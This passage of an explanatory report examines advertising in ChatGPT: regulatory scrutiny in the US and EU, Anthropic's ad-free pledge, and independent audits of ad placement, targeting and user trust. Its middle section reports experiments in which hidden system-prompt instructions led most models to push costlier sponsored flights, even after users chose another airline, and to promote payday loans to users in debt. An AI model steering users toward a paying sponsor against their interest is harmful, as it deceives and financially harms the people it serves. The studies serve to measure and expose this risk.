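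American legislators have mostly asked questions so far. On 22 January, Markey wrote to seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. He credited OpenAI with "important safeguards" but asked how they would work. He also asked whether OpenAI had tested ChatGPT's recommendations for manipulation, and whether any advertising deal would influence how it trained the model. The question about training concerns the weakest point of answer independence. He requested replies by 12 February, but OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February.

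Senator Markey later proposed a bill to stop chatbot companies from profiling minors or reusing what they type, with exceptions for replying to them and for safety. His office says the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it. The bill would put some of OpenAI's protections for children into law, but its limits on using minors' data wouldn't help adults, the intended audience for the ads.

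The states have more power to get answers. On 12 June a coalition of attorneys general, 42 of them according to Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, served OpenAI with a subpoena. It demands documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and older people, and the model's tendency to flatter users, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*. Together, these documents could show whether the people selling ads have any say in how engaging ChatGPT is. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and this one covers far more than ads. CBS News reported in September, in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, that the FTC has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over AI's risks to the public.

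OpenAI told the Associated Press that it took the concerns of the attorneys general seriously and would respond "constructively". In the agency's story, which ABC News published as *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026), the company also points to its age prediction, parental tools and ban on ads that target children. These measures are sensible, but they are more examples of rules that OpenAI chose for itself.

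A stronger reply is that a public promise has some legal force. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers, and in 2011 it accused Facebook of doing so by breaking its privacy promises. OpenAI would run the same risk if it secretly sold influence over answers while promising not to. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promises accurate, but it could do that by announcing a weaker promise before changing what it does.

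Europe is beginning to rely on legal duties rather than promises. OpenAI brought the ads to 31 European countries on 24 August, when it was still unclear how regulators would treat them, according to Hajdari (2026), in *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*. A week later, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine". This status brings the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million threshold for the status.

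From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses, act to reduce them and submit to independent audits. It must also publish a searchable record of its ads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, says the record will cover a year of ads and show who paid for each one, how long it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

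The European rules have two weak points. First, Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the Commission based its decision on ChatGPT's search feature, though many chats never search the web. They think the law may cover the rest of the chatbot as a "related system", but this is unsettled. Second, the Act's ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data applies to online platforms, and Constantin points out that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether EU rules can stop advertisers from targeting people based on sensitive things they tell an AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, still restricts how companies use health data and other sensitive information.

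Ciriello's complaint was accurate when he made it. It is becoming less accurate in Europe, where outsiders will soon have a right to inspect some of what OpenAI does. It remains largely accurate in the US because no law written for chatbot ads requires OpenAI to keep the rules it announced.

### An assistant with no advertisers

Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore stress, habits or the bedroom, depending on what seemed most useful. An ad-supported assistant would also consider whether there was something to sell. The aims of helping the user and selling something would often agree, but the user couldn't be sure when they didn't.

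Anthropic objects even to ads that are kept separate from the answer, as OpenAI's are. It argues that they reward a company for getting people to stay longer and return more often, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also says that developers don't yet fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behavior, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects. This is Anthropic's most distinctive argument, because those effects could occur even if everyone at the company acted in good faith. It applies to OpenAI only if advertising goals influence how ChatGPT is trained.

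Anthropic then made the argument in four television commercials titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation". It planned to show two during the Super Bowl on 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). TechRadar's *'I wonder why Anthropic would go for something so clearly dishonest'* describes one in which fitness advice turns into a pitch for insoles that make the wearer taller. The slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials didn't name OpenAI, but it was clearly the target.

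The campaign was also good business. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing journalist Mark Ritson calling it "the first piece of effective brand strategy the AI category has produced". Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so it was giving up income it didn't depend on while attacking a rival that had just chosen to run ads. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but its pledge is no more binding than OpenAI's. Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to "revisit this approach". It also hopes Claude will make purchases for users, and doesn't say whether it would take a commission.

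Altman said the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important principle for ads rules out what they showed. He said the company would "obviously never" run ads that way. Ars Technica reports that Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," and that Altman called Anthropic "authoritarian".

Altman was right that the commercials would mislead a viewer who took them as a description of ChatGPT. They showed a chatbot slipping a sales pitch into its advice, while OpenAI had promised to put labeled ads below its answers. The commercials are more defensible as a warning about where AI advertising might lead, since Altman himself had told Fridman that something similar was "dystopic". His reply also largely didn't address Anthropic's written argument, which was that even separate ads change what a company wants from its users.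 Showing that the ads are separate doesn't answer that.

His other reply was about access. He argued that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole US, which gives OpenAI "a differently-shaped problem". This is a good point, because although Anthropic has a free version, works with educators in more than 60 countries and gives nonprofits a discount, it doesn't have to pay for free users on anything like OpenAI's scale. Anthropic concedes that its choice has tradeoffs and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". But the comparison can't show that ads were necessary, because Altman made it days before the test began, when OpenAI was still serving those users without ads.

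Other rivals have taken positions between the two. Microsoft had ads in its Copilot chatbot before OpenAI did, according to Forrester, although Markey wrote in his letter that ChatGPT's ads were the first from a major AI company. Markey also notes that Meta planned to use people's conversations with its chatbot to personalize ads on Facebook and Instagram. This might raise the intimacy problem that worries Hitzig even for users who never see an ad in the chat. Google reportedly told advertisers in 2025 that it aimed to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot in 2026, and then denied it.

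## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether ads change ChatGPT's answers, who sees the ads, whether users will keep trusting the chatbot, and whether OpenAI's promises will last. Researchers have learned the most about who sees the ads. OpenAI holds almost all the evidence about users' trust in ChatGPT itself.

### Do ads change the answers?

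Ads could change an answer directly, if the model writing it were given the ad, or indirectly, if ad revenue influenced how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI says its design prevents the direct effect because ChatGPT isn't given an ad unless the user asks about it.

The layout of the ads matches OpenAI's description. The main independent audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026) by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa, found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The marketing firm SE Ranking reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that all 12,974 ads it collected appeared below the answer. But an answer could still be biased even if the ad below it is in a separate box.

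A better clue is how often ChatGPT's answers feature the companies that advertise. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that in SE Ranking's data, the advertiser was also a source cited in the answer in only 3.63% of placements, against 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* describes a test of 550 queries by Floodlight, which sells ad services. It found that the brand ChatGPT recommended was almost never the one advertising. If companies were buying their way into answers, the overlap should be larger. These counts could still miss a small bias. To find one, a researcher would need to know how often ChatGPT mentions the same companies when they aren't advertising.

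The marketing agency Seer Interactive thinks it has found a sign of indirect influence on ChatGPT's answers. In *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, the agency says the brands and sources in those answers began to shift on 1 December 2025, and calls this a "smoking gun". The timing is weak evidence, because Altman's "code red" push to improve ChatGPT began the same month and would also change its answers.

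Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of ChatGPT's answers with and without ads. The closest experiments test what models do when a company tells them to favor its sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant on a booking site. When a user wanted to fly to Mumbai, the model could suggest a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's flight on a similar schedule at $500 to $700. The researchers put the request to favor sponsors in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, which users normally don't see. They worded it as a suggestion, not a requirement, according to View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*.

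Most of the models recommended the expensive flight. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so 83% of the time, according to FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare*. In another version, the user asked to book the other airline, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored one in 94% of trials. Some models also pushed users who sounded wealthy towards the more expensive options.

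*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, in a request of about two dozen words, the rate fell to 1% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

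This remedy takes little effort, but the user has to think of it. The researchers also don't expect comparison shopping to help with their most worrying result. When they told the two OpenAI models to promote payday lenders and had a user describe money troubles, both models promoted such loans in all 200 trials. The open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

The general finding held up across both sets of models, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Maier and colleagues first got a sponsored rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%, because the model they used to grade the replies had run out of space to answer. Their rate for GPT-4o was also well below the original, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

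The experiments show that a few lines of instructions, hidden from users, are enough to steer a model's answers. The researchers wrote those instructions, so the results are not evidence that OpenAI steers ChatGPT, and OpenAI promises not to give it any like them. But because the models usually follow such instructions, the independence of ChatGPT's answers depends on what OpenAI chooses to do.

Ads can also reach a model through other companies' tools. AI agents often call outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads in what those services send back and found evidence of them on only 579 of 101,363 open servers. But just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they examined carried an explicit "sponsored" label, so a model could easily pass one on as an ordinary result. The researchers tested the servers,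 not ChatGPT, but OpenAI's separation of its own ads wouldn't block ads that arrive this way.

A direct effect of ads on answers would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask the same questions many times on free accounts that show ads and on free accounts that have opted out. Graders who didn't know which accounts the answers came from would then count how often the answers favored a current advertiser. Both groups would have to use the same model, so comparing Free with Plus might not work.

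That test would miss an indirect effect, because both groups would be using a model that OpenAI trained in the same way. To settle the indirect question, an auditor would need to see what OpenAI rewards in training and which measurements it uses to decide whether to release a new version. Outsiders' best substitute is probably to follow a few hundred companies and check whether ChatGPT recommends them more after they start advertising, compared with rivals that never advertise.

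### Who sees the ads, and do the exclusions hold?

Lurie and colleagues conducted a sock puppet audit, in which researchers run simulated accounts to see what a platform shows different kinds of people. In November, Pouryousef and colleagues called it the only audit of deployed chatbot ads they knew of.

The team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighborhood demographics. They ran 127,801 conversations, about 1,400 per account, using 335 prompts. ChatGPT showed 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in these conversations. Retail and information companies placed roughly 57% of the ads, and most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product.

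Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. Communicate Online gives the odds ratio as 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, meaning that the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% with each step. That sounds tiny, but it compounds. Over a difference of $50,000 the odds fall to 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36% of what they were. If 4% of conversations on an account from a $50,000 neighborhood carried an ad, only about 1.5% would on an account from a $100,000 one. (The published ratio is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 47%.)

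The researchers can't explain the pattern, and they don't claim that OpenAI aims ads at poorer people. Advertisers' choice of audiences may have produced it, or the simulated accounts may have held different kinds of conversation. Location is another possible cause, because OpenAI now offers geographic targeting and the researchers built their accounts around neighborhoods. They found no statistically significant link between race and ads, but they warn that their sample was too small to rule one out.

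Simulated accounts also can't show how ads are distributed among ChatGPT's real users. The gap may be wider among them, since people who can afford Plus can subscribe and see no ads.

Estimates of how often ads appear vary greatly. A WIRED reporter asked ChatGPT 500 questions and got an ad on about one in five of those that began a new conversation. The ads usually matched the question's general topic. The reporter called the tests rough. Several marketing companies have also published figures, including Evertune, which had ads from about 3,200 brands in its sample.

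| Who measured | What they asked | How often an ad appeared |
|---|---|---:|
| Lurie and colleagues | 335 prompts over 127,801 conversations | 2.8% |
| Evertune | Questions on a range of commercial topics | 13% |
| Floodlight | 550 consumer product queries | 16% |
| WIRED | 500 questions | 20% |
| SE Ranking | 50,006 commercial keywords | 26% |

The rates differ partly because they are based on different questions. SE Ranking chose phrases with commercial intent, where advertisers most want to appear. The rates also depend on the date. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reports that the share of the agency's tracked responses with ads rose significantly in about two weeks in July, so a single figure for how many ads ChatGPT shows would soon be out of date.

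The evidence on the sensitive-topic exclusion is indirect. Evertune found that pharmaceutical topics drew less than half as many ads as topics such as cars, hotels and banking, so OpenAI's restrictions seem to have some effect. Some ads still appeared with pharmaceutical topics, but a question about medicines isn't always about the user's own health.

SE Ranking's results are less favorable to OpenAI. The marketing firm judged 14.35% of the ads unrelated to the prompt, and Search Engine Land reports that the share was more than half in two categories, "Relationships" and "News & Politics". For example, a question about a newspaper subscription came with an ad from an electricity provider. Ads in the "News & Politics" category don't necessarily break OpenAI's rule, which names politics, because the category is much broader than the rule and includes questions that aren't political, such as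 the one about the newspaper. The off-topic ads are better evidence that the matching was poor, which matters because OpenAI relies on similar software to recognize sensitive conversations.

The boundary between fitness and health is blurred. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reports that when the auditors asked ChatGPT, "How can I build muscle?", it showed ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery. Most people would call that a fitness question, but it is about health when it comes from a teenager with an eating disorder or someone recovering from surgery.

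Advertisers have some control over how relevant their ads appear. Zhang and colleagues built their own ranking systems to test the context hints that advertisers supply. Adding hints to one ad, without changing the ad or its competitors, raised its chance of ranking first by 5 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the set of ads. Adding more hints usually raised it further. OpenAI's system may respond differently, but advertisers have an obvious reason to supply hints for every situation they can think of.

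A proper test of the exclusion for sensitive topics would pair an explicit prompt with an oblique one on the same subject, such as a request for a mattress "for my slipped disc" and another from someone who "can't sit down for long any more". People with no stake in the result would decide beforehand which prompts were sensitive. The rule for under-18s needs a separate test, using accounts that give a false age and write as teenagers do. To test for differences by income, researchers could run identical conversations from richer and poorer neighborhoods, but only OpenAI's records could show whether its advertisers, its auction or something else caused any difference.

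### Do users keep their trust?

On 26 March, 45 days after the test began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low ad dismissal rates. It gave these results as a reason to expand beyond the US. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong".

OpenAI hasn't published the data behind either statement. It didn't explain what it asked users, how many it asked or whom it compared them with. "No impact" would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI had randomly kept some users free of ads and found no difference in a large survey than if average satisfaction had merely stayed level while ChatGPT was improving in other ways. Low dismissal rates are ambiguous too, since people often scroll past ads without closing them.

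Independent surveys mostly measure things other than trust. A large majority of respondents to Forrester's survey predicted they would keep using a free tier with ads, but people often keep using services they don't much trust.

The most relevant experiment, described in *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), predates ads in ChatGPT and tested personalized ads embedded in a chatbot's replies. The 179 participants often didn't recognize the ads and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed ads, according to a summary in *LLMAdBench* (2026). Pouryousef and colleagues, citing the same experiment, add that people often missed the ads even when the reply disclosed them.

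People who haven't noticed an ad have no reason to trust the chatbot less, so a good trust score doesn't prove that ads do no harm. ChatGPT's labeled ads are much easier to spot than the ones in the experiment, so the experiment's rate of missed ads probably doesn't apply to them. It is more relevant to Sponsored Agents, which try to persuade users in conversation.

OpenAI could settle most of this itself by keeping a random group of free users without ads for a year or so, surveying them alongside users who see ads, and publishing the questions, sample sizes and margins of error. It should also count people who leave, because a survey of those who remain will miss the users who lost the most trust. The questions should cover behavior as well as opinion, such as whether people still ask ChatGPT about medical and family problems and whether they check its recommendations elsewhere before buying.

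### Do the promises last?

OpenAI's descriptions of how it targets ads changed a good deal between January and August. On 16 January, Simo wrote that the first ads would appear when there was something relevant "based on your current conversation", which is contextual targeting. She also wrote in that post that users could turn off personalization, which could have suggested that targeting would later go beyond the current conversation.

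On 9 February, 24 days later, OpenAI said in a post that it was matching ads to "the topic of your conversation, your past chats, and past interactions with ads". An illustration in the post also listed memory. Using past chats made it technically possible for Senator Markey's fear about conversations during a crisis to come true, and OpenAI didn't say in the post whether it excluded chats on sensitive subjects.

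By 31 August, OpenAI said its ad system used the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, "context from the user's broader ChatGPT experience". On the same day, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI picked ads from the current topic and not from past chats or memories. That is what a user would see where personalization is unavailable or switched off.

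The August post also listed custom audiences, which are groups of people that an advertiser defines and asks OpenAI to reach. On other platforms, a shop typically does this by uploading a list of its customers. Two more tools track what people do after seeing an ad. A pixel is code on the advertiser's website that reports what a visitor does there, such as making a purchase. A conversions API sends similar reports from the advertiser's own servers. OpenAI can use these reports to look for more people likely to buy.

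None of these changes clearly broke a promise. When OpenAI introduced the original details in January and February, it used phrases such as "to start" and "during the test". Those qualifiers cover both the move to past chats and the spread of ads to people who aren't logged in. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* connects the spread to advertisers' complaints that they couldn't find enough ad space to spend their budgets on. The advertising policy has also kept changing. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August.

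Conversion tracking is consistent with OpenAI's privacy promise, though many users might not expect it to be. OpenAI promised not to give advertisers people's chats or personal details, but it did not promise to limit what advertisers could tell it. The new tools let advertisers send OpenAI information, so it can now learn whether someone who asked ChatGPT about boots then bought a pair.

Custom audiences come closest to conflicting with what OpenAI has said. In February it said it would build "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting". An audience of 50 past customers would be narrow in a way that one of 100,000 is not. Whether OpenAI has kept its word therefore depends on the smallest audience it will accept and on how far advertisers can narrow that audience by location and topic.

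OpenAI's firmest promises still stand, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Outsiders have repeatedly seen that ads are separate from answers. Search Engine Land reported that Glenn Gabe, a marketer, confirmed in March that ads weren't showing on Plus accounts. No one has produced evidence that OpenAI sells conversations or lets advertisers alter answers, but no outsider has been able to check its systems. The bans on ads for under-18s and near sensitive topics also stand, but OpenAI made them only for the test, so it could relax them, as it relaxed its targeting, without breaking its word.

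Researchers could check whether the personalization setting works. They would give one group of accounts a long history of chats on a topic such as expecting a baby, and leave another group with none. They would then ask the same question about weekend trips from every account. The ads might well differ between the groups with personalization on. If they still differed by more than chance with it off, OpenAI would have broken a promise that it has said will always hold.
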